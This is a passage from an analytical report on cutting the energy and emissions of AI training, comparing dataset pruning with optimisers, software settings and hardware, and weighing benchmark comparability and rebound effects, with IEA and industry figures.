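Pruning removes a third of the energy whether it comes before or after the other savings, but when it comes after them, that third is a much smaller amount. The order doesn't change the final 20 kWh, but it does change how much of the total saving each measure appears to account for.

The second case is only illustrative, because its factor of four comes from López-Rauhut and colleagues, who trained a vision transformer on a different GPU and started with every setting off. ResNet-50 has no attention layers, so the fast attention kernel would not help. With the gains from mixed precision and compilation alone, the factor would be about 3.1, the run would use 38 kWh, and pruning would save about 12 kWh. A team that already trains in mixed precision has little left to gain from software, so pruning would still save it close to the full third.

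### When savings overlap

Two measures that both lower the number of samples processed may remove the same redundancy. In the earlier example, dynamic pruning skips half of the easy 70% of ImageNet in each epoch, a cut of 35%. If the team has already deleted a quarter of the dataset, all of it easy images, fewer easy images remain to skip. The program then processes 672,000 images per epoch, not the 624,000 expected if the 35% cut still applied in full. Accuracy losses can also compound, since two cuts that are harmless separately may together remove too much. If Muon gets more out of each example partly by learning rare patterns sooner, its advantage over AdamW could also grow or shrink on a pruned dataset, and the comparisons covered earlier do not show which.

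A data-loading bottleneck can prevent a saving altogether. On the full dataset, Wilson and colleagues' machine processed about 525 photographs a second. If software made the GPU four times as fast, the disk and CPU would have to supply about 2,100 a second, or the GPU would wait. The link between computer and GPU can also be a limit. When López-Rauhut and colleagues cut its bandwidth to a quarter, their server processed 3% fewer images per joule, and at a sixty-fourth it processed 47% fewer. Slow loading may also explain why pruning saved 33% on ResNet-50 instead of 25%. If so, fixing the loader first would reduce pruning's saving on the 30 kWh run from 10 kWh to about 7.

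It is better to tune the software before choosing a subset. If selection takes a full training run, about three pruned ResNet-50 runs save enough energy to make up for it. Faster software doesn't change that number, because it also reduces the energy used for selection. But if a team selects first, using 118 kWh, and tunes its software afterwards, pruning saves only 10 kWh on each later run, so it takes about 12 runs to recover the energy used for selection.

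On a very clean grid, machine time can add more emissions than electricity. The 39 kWh saved by pruning avoids about 17 kg of CO2e on the average grid but less than 1 kg on Lesotho's. There, the run's electricity emits 2.5 kg, while its share of embodied emissions is about 4 kg on a busy machine. A power cap that saves 21% of the energy but makes the run 18% longer would then save 0.5 kg of operational emissions and add 0.7 kg of embodied ones. Pruning does better here because it also shortens the run, which frees the machine for other work.

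### Training, experiments and inference

A measure can reduce only the part of the footprint it affects, and estimates of inference's share of AI's energy use differ sharply. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centers and power grids, puts inference at a minority of the energy used for AI computing. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026*, from the same month, attributes the vast majority to inference, citing data from large cloud companies. Older estimates collected by Newkirk and colleagues put inference at 35% to 60% of machine-learning energy. Newkirk and colleagues also cite a projection by the equipment maker Schneider Electric that inference will make up 85% of AI computing load by 2028.

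Figures for individual companies are firmer, although they describe computing capacity or spending, not energy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference, with more going to R&D in 2024. According to press reports that Epoch AI compiled, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a 60:40 split.

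These companies are not typical of all AI use. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, advertising and other firms' products, and inference took up 70% of Meta's AI power capacity in its older figures. That could explain part of the disagreement, since a leading laboratory can use most of its compute for R&D while the industry as a whole uses most of its energy for inference.

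Most R&D compute goes to experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs that produced released models accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and, at two smaller Chinese developers, 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). The rest went to trial runs, generating synthetic data and other research. GPUs tend to be idle more often during experiments, so the final runs' share of energy may be somewhat higher than their share of spending.

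If OpenAI's 2024 proportion still held in 2025, its final runs took about 5% of its compute. Cutting the samples in those runs by a quarter would then have saved a little over 1% of the total. Pruning could save more if the experiments also used the smaller dataset. Wilson and colleagues point to methods that use subsets to speed up the search for good training settings. Pruning would still not help with experiments that use a fixed number of tokens.

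The proportions are different at Ai2, a non-profit laboratory. Morrison and colleagues count 813 development runs there that used 459 MWh, and final training runs that used 913 MWh. Ai2 did not serve the models to the public itself, so final training used two thirds of the GPU energy it recorded.

*Measured from the feed* (2026) models the environmental impact of specialised text-to-video systems in a consumer product and finds that inference is the largest source of every type of impact in 2026. Halving how often developers retrain the models would cut emissions by 16.6%, so training accounts for roughly a third of the total. The training share is less certain than the inference share because the training data come from a few small open systems, while the inference data come from a large commercial one.

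### Savings that continue after training

A leaner architecture also saves electricity each time someone uses the model, whereas pruning the dataset saves it only in training and storage, and the storage saving is tiny. Deleting a quarter of ImageNet-1K saves about 2 kWh a year for each copy on disk.

Morrison and colleagues' measurements allow a comparison of the two over a model's lifetime. The table shows the energy used for training plus the energy used to answer chat prompts at one request per second on a single GPU. The middle row assumes that training on a quarter fewer tokens uses a quarter less energy.

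| Model | Training (MWh) | With 1 billion requests (MWh) | With 10 billion requests (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B (dense) | 157 | 306 | 1,649 |
| OLMo 2 7B, a quarter fewer tokens | 118 | 267 | 1,610 |
| OLMoE (mixture of experts) | 54 | 117 | 683 |

Training on fewer tokens cuts total energy by 13% after a billion requests and by 2% after ten billion. The mixture-of-experts model cuts it by about 60% in both cases. These figures count only GPU energy, and the models were not matched for quality, so 60% is not a fair estimate of what a team would save by switching architecture. A busier GPU would also use far less energy per request, so inference would match OLMo 2 7B's training energy after about 21 billion requests instead of one billion.

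Training on more tokens can sometimes reduce total emissions. A small model trained for longer than is efficient for training alone can do work that would otherwise need a larger model, and it then uses less energy to run. Meta took this approach, increasing its training data from about 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. In Morrison and colleagues' tables, training Llama 3.1 8B emitted 420 tonnes of CO2e and training Llama 2 13B emitted 62 tonnes, but the 8B model emitted 15–67% less per request. At those rates, it would offset its extra training emissions after roughly 40 to 290 billion requests. The range is rough because Meta changed how it estimated training emissions between the two models.

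Not all model-side changes carry over like this. Muon doesn't change the size of the finished network, so, like pruning, it saves energy only in training. Low-precision arithmetic and power caps can save energy in both phases, but each needs to be tuned again for inference, where small batches can make them increase energy use.

### Which measure should come first?

A laboratory with its own server should start by adjusting the software settings and data loader and switching the machine off when idle. These changes take little effort to try and require neither new hardware nor a smaller dataset. After that, a power cap is worth a short test. A new GPU makes sense only if the current one is old and busy and the grid is fairly dirty.

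Teams that rent machines can usually choose a region, and they should first pick one with a cleaner grid. They should then favour measures that shorten the run over ones that lengthen it.

Pruning is the first method to try for fine-tuning, where a small, well-chosen fraction of the examples can be enough. It also suits teams that train repeatedly on one dataset, provided they first check whether training on all the data for fewer epochs works just as well.

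Developers of large language models have the most to gain from more efficient architectures and low-precision arithmetic, followed by better optimisers, because these reduce the energy needed to process the same text.

Companies that serve a model to many users should first consider its size. *Small is Sufficient* (2025) projects that inference in US data centers would use 111% more energy if everyone switched to the best-performing models. Companies should also match the number of running machines to demand. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* cites systems that do this and also adjust chip speed, and reports that they cut operational carbon by up to 50% while meeting response-time targets.

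The publisher of a popular dataset is in the best position to prune it, because thousands of users could share the saving from a single selection run.

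## Is it easier to change the model than the dataset?

Most researchers train on datasets that others published, and no single team can shrink ImageNet for everyone. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that this gives model-side changes an advantage. A team can adopt a new optimiser, chip or schedule on its own, whereas training on fewer examples can make its results hard to compare with published ones.

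A team can delete images from its own copy of a dataset without anyone's permission. The claim that model changes are easier to adopt than dataset changes therefore depends almost entirely on the need to keep results comparable, and on the assumption that model changes face fewer obstacles.

### What a smaller dataset does to a comparison

Suppose a team trains a new image classifier on 75% of ImageNet-1K and reaches 78.9% accuracy, while a published model trained on the full training set reached 79.2% on the same test images. The team can't tell whether the 0.3-point gap comes from a worse design or from the missing images.

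A team that trains on 75% of a dataset would have to retrain a rival model on the same 75% to compare the two fairly. At ResNet-50's energy use, retraining the rival takes 79 kWh, while pruning saves 39 kWh on the team's own run. Retraining one rival therefore uses about as much energy as pruning saves in two runs. A team that keeps the full dataset can use the rival's existing score without retraining it.

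Changing the optimiser can cause the same confusion. If the team trains its new design with Muon and the published rival used AdamW, either the design or the optimiser could explain a difference in results. Kasimbeg and colleagues list the joint design of optimisers and models among the factors that hide how well an optimiser works. Changing the dataset causes more trouble mainly because researchers conventionally compare models on a fixed dataset, and optimisers on a fixed dataset and model.

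Accuracy scores stay comparable when chips and software change, but running times do not. When Kasimbeg and colleagues moved the AlgoPerf benchmark from eight V100 GPUs to four A100s, they had to recalibrate the time limits. The same algorithm can also give different results in different software. The winning entry reached its targets on a different set of tasks when it was rewritten for JAX, an alternative to PyTorch.

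### Benchmark rules

The rules of the main training benchmarks show which changes a team can make and still compare its results like for like.

| Benchmark | Data | Model | Training algorithm | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoPerf | Fixed | Fixed | Free | Fixed |
| MLPerf Training, closed division | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Free |
| MLPerf Training, open division | Named by the benchmark | Free | Free | Free |
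| NanoGPT speedrun | Fixed stream of tokens | Free | Free | Fixed |

AlgoPerf supports the claim for training algorithms, and MLPerf's closed division supports it for chips. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*, the closed division compares hardware and software, so every entrant must use the reference model and optimiser. A team that used Muon instead would have to enter the open division, which accepts "any ML approach" that reaches the target quality.

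That wording also seems to allow training on a subset. MLPerf measures the time to reach a target, and Kanter, one of its developers, gives the example of 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet. A team that reached 75.9% using three quarters of the images would have met the same standard as everyone else. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, anyone who compares an open result with a closed one is asked to state how the open result departs from the closed rules. Results from a smaller dataset could carry a similar label.

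The organisers of MLPerf Training can also choose a smaller dataset. One test in the June 2026 round trains a language model with eight billion weights on a subset of C4, a large collection of web text (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducing AMD MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission Result*). Every entrant uses the same subset, so the results remain comparable.

AlgoPerf also lets entrants write the function that picks the examples for each batch, so an entry could presumably skip redundant ones, as dynamic pruning does. But the published descriptions of the 13 entries in the 2026 round mention only optimisers.

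The nanoGPT speedrun is a race to train a small language model to a set loss on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight H100 GPUs. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, allows almost any change except to the stream of training tokens. In January 2025, one contributor split the text into tokens differently and finished in 2.77 minutes, when the record was 2.99. Jordan called the run interesting but outside the rules.

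However, the rule fixes the order of the text and lets entrants choose how much of it to use. The original program needed 10 billion tokens to reach the target, and by early 2025 the record holders needed 0.73 billion. Entrants have therefore cut the data used by 93% without changing the dataset, and anyone repeating the record now downloads only the beginning of the collection. The results stay comparable because everyone starts from the same stream and aims for the same loss.

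The contest rewards speed, which is an imperfect guide to energy use. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 81.2 seconds in the run described in *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026). A similar server drew 7.8 kW in its most demanding training run, and at that power the 81-second run would use about 0.18 kWh. But the recorded time excludes compilation, which adds around seven minutes the first time someone runs the code, according to snimu's later copy of *Modded-NanoGPT*. Even at the server's idle power of 1.8 kW, seven minutes of compilation would use about 0.21 kWh, more than the timed run.

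### How Muon spread

The Muon optimizer is the best example of a model-side change that teams adopted one by one. Jordan introduced it to the speedrun on 4 October 2024, and the record dropped from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Two weeks later, Jordan had spread its extra arithmetic across the GPUs. That month Jordan also scaled the recipe up to 1.5 billion weights. The resulting model matched an older one of the same size on one test for $233 of computing instead of $576, although part of the saving came from architecture changes.

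In early 2025, Jingyuan Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, adapted Muon for larger models by adding weight decay and rescaling the update for each group of weights. Moonshot used a modified version to train Kimi K2, and Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5, both released in July 2025. In 2026, DeepSeek trained its V4 models with Muon, citing Jordan's work and Liu's.

Muon went from a hobbyists' contest to a model with 1.6 trillion weights in at most about two years. No standards body had to approve it, and no company had to wait for its competitors before using it. This fits well with the claim that it is easier to change the model than the dataset.

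But Muon is an example picked for its success. Lion and Sophia were just as easy to adopt, and they did worse than AdamW when Kaddour and colleagues tested them. The companies that adopted Muon also had engineers who could rewrite it. DeepSeek, for example, developed its own way of dividing the optimiser's work among GPUs. DeepSeek said it adopted Muon for faster convergence and more stable training, so Muon's spread is evidence that developers adopt what improves their models, with any energy saving as a side effect.

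Pruned datasets have no comparable record. Wilson and colleagues treat a shared, pruned ImageNet as something that could have happened but didn't. One could be shared on the Hugging Face Hub, a site for models and datasets, which held 876 versions, copies and derivatives of ImageNet on 1 December 2025. The 214 with "imagenet-1k" in their names had over 2.5 million downloads in total.

### The survey of ten methods

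Wilson and colleagues' main evidence about behaviour comes from the ten subset-selection papers mentioned at the start. Although eight of them cited computational efficiency as a motive, only six reported how much time their method saved, and only one reported energy. Two also cited storage, and two cited opening AI research to people without large computers.

A team that wants to prune its dataset needs those figures, because selecting the data can use as many resources as a full training run, so leaving them out makes pruning harder to adopt. But Wilson and colleagues chose the ten papers themselves and don't name them, and the survey covers what researchers report, not which methods other teams use.

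The survey also has no counterpart for model-side methods, where energy reporting is no better. Of the optimiser studies covered earlier, only Almog's test of small classifiers on a laptop estimated energy. The others counted steps, tokens or hours, and the studies of 8-bit and 4-bit training reported speeds but no electricity readings. If missing energy figures show that data frugality is more preached than practised, the same is true of energy-efficient training algorithms.

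### Obstacles to changing the model

A new optimiser has settings that a team must tune. Akhtar and colleagues calculated how far a team would fall short of the best result if it could try only some of their 23 settings, chosen at random.

| Settings tried | Shortfall with AdamW | Shortfall with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

The shortfall is measured in validation loss averaged over the run. Muon's shortfall was larger at every budget, though Muon could have done better with a different set of settings from the 23 that Akhtar and colleagues included.

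Each trial lasted a fifth as long as a full run, so trying five settings took as much computation as one full run, and trying all 23 took as much as four or five. Choosing a subset with Dyn-Unc also takes about one full run, and both are done only once. If Muon then saved 29% of the computation in each later run, the team would need three or four runs to make up for a five-setting search, about the same as for pruning. AdamW needs some tuning too, but many teams can start from settings that worked for others.

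Small improvements can take many trials. Three Yale students set the 81.2-second speedrun record by adding a small adjustable gate to the attention layers, which let them train for 30 fewer steps. The change saved 0.6 seconds and came after dozens of failed experiments. One trial run of that length takes as much time as the change saves over 135 later runs. Electricity use would be the wrong standard for a class project run on GPUs that other people provided. But a laboratory that tests its own designs to save energy has to weigh the energy its trials use against later savings in the same way.

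Some changes are impossible on older chips. In López-Rauhut and colleagues' tests, only NVIDIA's two newest generations supported compilation, mixed precision and fast attention together. Cards from 2018 and 2019 lacked fast attention. Cards from before 2018 could not use compilation, and mixed precision made them slower. A laboratory with such cards has to buy new ones before it can make the cheapest and largest software savings, whereas training on fewer images works on any chip.

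Users of shared machines have even less control. Setting a power limit on an NVIDIA GPU normally requires administrator rights. A student usually can't choose which grid supplies a university cluster, which chips it contains or whether idle servers stay on. The cluster's operator may be glad to make these changes, but a research team can't make them alone. The student can still choose an optimiser, switch on mixed precision or delete images.

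López-Rauhut and colleagues add that universities, small companies and individuals rarely have staff dedicated to improving efficiency, so they depend on the software's default settings.

### Software defaults

Software defaults can make a large difference to energy use. PyTorch used the TF32 number format by default until version 1.12, so teams saved electricity without knowing the format existed. Version 1.12 switched it off to improve accuracy. Based on López-Rauhut and colleagues' measurements, a laboratory that installed the update and changed nothing else would have used about 85% more electricity per image.

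Any team could have reversed this with one line of code, but only if someone noticed it. Since version 1.12, teams have had to switch on TF32 or mixed precision themselves, and they also have to request compilation. Such measures take each team very little effort, but they are less easy to adopt than they seem, because every team has to know about the settings and the program's output doesn't show that anything is missing.

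The same mechanism could save energy. PyTorch's maintainers can lower the electricity use of thousands of teams by changing one default, without persuading each one. Publishers of dataset software have similar power. A loader that delivered a pruned ImageNet unless the user asked for the full one would probably change more training runs than a recommendation to use the pruned version. It would also change people's results, so the PyTorch maintainers' caution about accuracy applies here too.

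### Who can already shrink their data alone?

Companies that develop large language models can change their data freely because they don't have to match anybody else's training set. They filter and deduplicate private collections of text. DeepSeek trained V4 on its own collection of more than 32 trillion tokens, with a new attention design and a new optimiser, then compared the finished models with Google's and OpenAI's on public tests. Nobody outside those companies knows exactly what their models were trained on, but the comparison still works because users care how well the product performs.

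Outsiders can't tell how much of V4's improvement came from the data and how much from the architecture or Muon. This matters to researchers who want to explain a result, but much less to a company that wants a better model.

The comparability problem is therefore greatest for research that uses relatively little energy. It constrains researchers who publish on standard benchmarks such as ImageNet, but ImageNet training runs over nine years probably used about 5 GWh in total. Training V4-Pro alone took 9 to 13 GWh, by the rough estimate given earlier, and its developer was free to use less data.

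Wilson and colleagues suggest several reasons why such companies keep their datasets large. Scaling laws predict that more data will bring better results, private data give a company an advantage over competitors, and managers fear discarding data that may prove useful. Selecting data carefully can also seem too expensive at that size. Processing data also causes emissions. For BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, data processing, tokenisation and benchmarking together emitted 3.3 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, 5% of the project's total.

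None of these reasons has to do with comparing results, so a common benchmark subset would not remove them.

### Making smaller datasets comparable

For academic research, the most direct remedy is for everyone to use the same smaller dataset. This has already happened with ImageNet. The full dataset has over 14 million images in about 21,000 categories, but most researchers use ImageNet-1K, a subset with 9% of the images.

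Switching to a pruned dataset would use extra energy at first, because the old scores would no longer serve as a reference and well-known networks would have to be retrained. Retraining 50 of them on a 75% subset, each at ResNet-50's energy use, would take about 4.1 MWh, including one run to select the subset. Later users would make up for that after about 105 runs, saving 39 kWh each. Wilson and colleagues estimate that researchers carried out around 5,000 ImageNet runs a year, so this would take about a week if all of them switched and five months if only one in twenty did. Either way, the energy needed is small compared with the possible saving, and getting researchers to switch together is the harder problem.

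Sharing one subset could also favour some designs over others. He and colleagues used one network to choose a subset, then trained two others on it. Both lost only a little accuracy, but they lost different amounts. Researchers sometimes claim progress on differences of that size, so the subset could change which network comes out ahead. Deleting examples at random would avoid favouring the network used for choosing, but it reduces accuracy more.

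Wilson and colleagues also propose lasting leaderboards with streamed access to the data, so that researchers needn't download the files or retrain the same baselines. This would help with full datasets too. They want leaderboards to include kilowatt-hours, which they say would generalise across hardware and time. That seems doubtful, because the same training run uses much less electricity on a newer chip. An old algorithm on a 2026 GPU could outrank a better one tested in 2020. AlgoPerf avoids this by fixing the hardware, but then the organisers have to rerun every entry when they replace the machines.

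They also propose "Data-Pareto" reporting, which would measure a model's performance relative to the number of examples it trained on. This could reward models for using less data even when they save little or no energy. Zheng and colleagues found that a network can train on a tenth of the images and still process as many samples, and use about as much energy, as one trained on all of them.

Contests in data efficiency have the same weakness. Wilson and colleagues recommend BabyLM, in which entrants train language models on small amounts of text. *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a spin-off from the speedrun, shows that such a contest need not save energy. Entrants get 100 million tokens and unlimited computing, and the lowest loss wins. The organisers welcome large models and computationally heavy optimisers, because the goal is to learn as much as possible from the text however long it takes. This research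 is useful for fields where data are scarce, but it could easily raise electricity use. A contest that counted energy as well as data would be a better fit. Judging by its name, Wilson and colleagues' other example, Energy Efficient Image Processing, does aim to save energy.

Shared storage, which they also recommend, would save less. If every ImageNet run left one copy on disk for a year, the copies would together use about 360 MWh, or about 7% of the electricity they estimate for training.

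Reporting rules avoid the comparability problem because they don't require anyone to change their data. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, requires authors to report the computing they used and gives related awards. Wilson and colleagues want other conferences to do the same. The benefit depends on what authors must report. When Wilson and colleagues pruned ImageNet for ResNet-50, training time fell by 40% and energy by 33%, so reporting only GPU-hours would have overstated the energy saving. Reports in kilowatt-hours are subject to the measurement errors described earlier, which can reach 40%, but even rough figures would show when a selection method uses more energy than it saves.

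They expect authors to complain about the extra work, and they note that researchers once raised similar objections to releasing code. A mandatory form would also cover papers on optimisers and number formats, most of which don't report electricity use either.

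## Do efficiency gains reduce AI's total environmental impact?

The savings described so far apply to a fixed amount of work, such as one training run or a set number of requests. AI's total impact also depends on how much people use it, and they may use it more once each run costs less. Economists call this extra use the rebound effect. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) traces the idea to William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption, because coal power became cheap enough for new uses. Many writers on AI call a large rebound the Jevons paradox.

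### A small calculation

Suppose a laboratory trains 1,000 networks a year at 118 kWh each, the figure for the ResNet-50 run used earlier. It uses 118 MWh. New software then halves the energy per run, so the laboratory expects to save 59 MWh. The rebound is the share of that saving it loses by training more:

$$
\text{rebound} = \frac{\text{expected saving} - \text{actual saving}}{\text{expected saving}}
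$$

| Runs after the update | Energy used (MWh) | Actual saving (MWh) | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59 | 59 | 0% |
| 1,500 | 88.5 | 29.5 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 118 | 0 | 100% |
| 2,500 | 147.5 | −29.5 | 150% |

A rebound above 100%, which economists call backfire, leaves energy use higher than before. Whether it happens depends on how strongly demand responds to cost. In the simplest model, a 1% fall in the cost of a run leads to about $\varepsilon$% more runs. If energy and cost per run both fall by a factor of $g$, total energy use changes by a factor of $g^{\varepsilon-1}$. It falls when $\varepsilon$ is below 1 and rises when $\varepsilon$ is above 1. In the last row of the table, $\varepsilon$ is about 1.3.

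Energy use and cost rarely fall together, though. If electricity costs $0.15 per kWh and a GPU rents for $1.50 an hour, the 204-hour ResNet-50 run costs about $306 in rent and only about $18 in electricity. A power cap saves electricity but lengthens the run, so a team that rents its GPU pays more and has no reason to train more. Faster software, a better optimiser or a smaller dataset shortens the run and cuts the rent, so these measures are more likely to cause a rebound.

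### Growth that would have come anyway

Higher energy use after an efficiency gain doesn't prove that the gain caused the rise. Suppose the laboratory had hired more researchers and already planned to train 2,000 networks, but trained 2,500 after the update and used 25% more energy than the year before. Without the update, the 2,000 planned runs would have used 236 MWh. The laboratory used 147.5 MWh, so the update saved 88.5 MWh of an expected 118 MWh. The rebound is then 25%, compared with 150% when measured against the previous year's energy use.

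Measuring a rebound therefore requires an estimate of how much computing people would have done without the efficiency gain. Economists have made such estimates for whole economies. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which a 5% efficiency improvement in every sector led to a rebound of 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run. Another study estimated a long-run rebound of 87% for Spain. In all these cases, efficiency still saved some energy. But these estimates cover all uses of energy, and demand for AI may respond more strongly to cost.

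The evidence for AI is weaker. Schön and colleagues point to Meta, where electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains. Meta's researchers said the gains had led to new uses of AI. Their account is plausible because they saw the decisions being made, but they had no comparison to show how demand would have changed without the gains. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a literature review, found that only 31% of the studies of AI's systemic effects addressed rebound.

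### A laboratory that keeps its new GPUs busy

López-Rauhut and colleagues calculated how a rebound could affect one laboratory's emissions. In the heavy-use version of their upgrade scenarios, the daily workload stayed constant. They compared this with a scenario in which the laboratory trained on more images after every hardware or software upgrade, keeping the GPU busy 90% of the time. The table gives total emissions over the six years, including those from manufacturing.

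| Country | Old GPU, constant workload | Two new GPUs, constant workload | Two new GPUs, always 90% busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 6,480 kg | 5,284 kg | 14,172 kg |
| Germany | 3,872 kg | 3,482 kg | 8,149 kg |
| South-central Sweden | 1,161 kg | 1,589 kg | 1,863 kg |

With a constant workload, the two upgrades saved 0.4 tonnes in Germany and 1.2 tonnes in Poland. Filling the new GPUs with extra work added 4.7 and 8.9 tonnes.

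Software updates had a similar result. The German laboratory emitted 5,232 kg if it kept its old GPU and never updated PyTorch. Updating saved 1,360 kg if the workload stayed constant, but if the laboratory used the freed time for more training, it emitted 5,261 kg, a rebound of just over 100%.

López-Rauhut and colleagues measured the efficiency of the hardware and software but assumed the growth in workload. Their scenario with GPUs busy 90% of the time, which is near the upper limit for a single machine, shows how large a rebound could be, but it does not show that laboratories behave this way. In their scenario where the workload doubles every three years whatever the hardware, an upgrade could still cut emissions.

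The laboratory also did more training per unit of emissions. Judging by electricity use, the German server with two new GPUs processed at least three times as many images in the busy scenario as in the constant one. Its total emissions were twice as high as if it had kept the old GPU and a constant workload, but its emissions per image were more than a third lower.

### AI's total electricity use

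The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centers used 415 TWh (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 17%. Its summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reports that electricity use in AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025.

The central projection in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (IEA, 2026) is that data centers will use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. AI-focused data centers account for 465 TWh of that, more than three times their 2025 level. This implies that they used about 150 TWh in 2025 and will be responsible for around two thirds of the growth. *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) reports roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030, from another IEA scenario.

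These totals rose while AI became much more efficient. The IEA says energy use per task has dropped at least tenfold a year. Google reported that the energy used by the median text prompt to its Gemini apps fell by a factor of 33 in one year, and the IEA puts the resulting energy use at 0.24 watt-hours per prompt.

If energy per task fell tenfold while electricity use rose by half, AI-focused data centers did about 15 times as much work of the same kind. This estimate is rough because the 50% rise includes training. Major AI providers reported only three times as many active users, so much of the growth must have come from heavier use or training. According to the IEA, generating video, long chains of reasoning and multi-step agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer.

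By comparison, short answers use little electricity. Ten billion requests a day, about as many as the world's internet searches, would use roughly 3.6 TWh a year at a generous 1 watt-hour each. That is less than 1% of what data centers use now. The IEA concludes that most of the planned capacity must be for other work, but no company that publishes its energy per request has said how it will divide that capacity.

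The IEA describes the spread of cheaper and more capable AI as an example of the Jevons paradox. However, its High Efficiency Case assumes that models become more efficient while demand for AI follows the same path as in the central projection. The case therefore excludes any rebound by design, and shows how much efficiency could save if people did not use more AI as it became cheaper.

A shortage of parts also affects the rebound. Makers of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, can supply enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year until the end of 2027. While chips are scarce, companies are likely to run all those they can get. More efficient software then lets each chip do more work but barely reduces total power use, because the chips keep running. Total power use also can't rise much in response until factories make more chips.

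### When efficiency kept up with demand

Data center electricity use stayed nearly constant through the 2010s while the industry grew, according to Guidi, Dominici and colleagues in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*. Operators improved cooling, used servers more fully and reduced the power that idle machines drew. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) cites a comparison in which data center workload grew by 340% and energy use by only 20–70%. Energy per unit of work therefore fell by 61–73%, which offset most of the growth in workload.

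*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* argues that this worked because earlier demand for computing was limited, whereas AI models that reason can keep using more computing with no obvious limit. Some of the earlier gains also can't be repeated. The best data centers already have a PUE of about 1.1, so removing their entire overhead would save only about 9% of their electricity. Chips are still becoming more efficient each year, but the IEA says the improvement is slowing.

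### The forecast that training emissions would shrink

In 2022, David Patterson and colleagues at Google forecast that the carbon footprint of machine learning training would plateau and then shrink. The forecast depended on the whole field adopting practices that Google already used: efficient models, specialised chips, well-run cloud data centers and locations with clean electricity. Google's 2024 environmental report, quoted in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data*, says such methods can cut the energy used to train a model by up to 100 times and the emissions by up to 1,000 times.

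AI's total footprint has not plateaued. The IEA expects emissions from all data centers to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions. Guidi and colleagues estimate that 403 very large data centers in the United States emitted more than 52 million tonnes of CO2 between May 2024 and April 2025. They assumed the sites ran at 66% of capacity on average. At 50%, the same method would give about 39 million tonnes. The sites also run many services besides AI.

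Training's impact alone is harder to estimate because few estimates separate it from other uses. Electricity use in AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025, so training's electricity use would have stayed level only if its share had fallen by a third, for example from 45% to 30%. Inference has been taking a growing share, but a drop that large in a year seems unlikely. A cleaner electricity supply could have offset some of the emissions from any increase.

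Savings per operation were not enough to lower training emissions between the two Llama models compared earlier. By Meta's estimates, training the newer, smaller model emitted nearly seven times as much as training the older one, partly because Meta used far more text.

The forecast depended on developers adopting every practice on the list, and many have not. Patterson and colleagues were right that the energy needed for a given task could fall a great deal. But they expected the total to fall too, and developers used much of the gain to train on more data.

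### Falling emissions per petaflop

Companies often report emissions per unit of computing, which can fall while total emissions rise. In its December 2026 post, NVIDIA says it has met two climate targets ahead of their 2030 deadline. One was for total emissions from its own operations and the electricity it buys, which fell by nearly 85% in three years, to 10,390 tonnes.

The second target covers customers' use of NVIDIA's GPUs, and is for emissions per petaflop of computing performance (a quadrillion operations per second). Those fell from 0.749 to 0.185 tonnes, a factor of about four. If NVIDIA sold more than four times as much computing performance at the end of the period as at the beginning, total emissions from using its products rose:

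$$
\frac{0.185}{0.749} \times 6 \approx 1.48
$$

If six times as much performance were sold, for example, emissions would be 48% higher. NVIDIA gives no total for this category but acknowledges that electricity use is growing with demand.

NVIDIA's absolute target covered a small part of its footprint. Morand and colleagues estimate that making the AI cards NVIDIA sold in one year caused about 698,000 tonnes of emissions, some 67 times the company's operational emissions. NVIDIA is now leaving the Science-Based Targets initiative, which assesses such targets, because it has met its own.

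### Could AI save more than it uses?

AI may also reduce emissions in other industries. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save more than 13 exajoules of energy in 2035. That is about 3,600 TWh, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption, and far more than data centers are likely to use. However, this saving depends on companies overcoming a lack of skills, data and digital equipment. A factory control system may also need very little of the computing that the new data centers provide.

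In the same report, the IEA estimates that faster economic growth due to AI could raise global energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which could roughly cancel the potential savings. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) warns that AI also lowers the cost of extracting oil and gas, which can increase demand for them. The 2026 literature review mentioned above found no studies that explicitly assessed whether AI reinforces industries with high emissions, so nobody can yet say with confidence which effect is larger.

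### Smaller datasets can cause a rebound too

The same objection applies to dataset reduction. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers with smaller datasets might run more experiments instead of using less energy.

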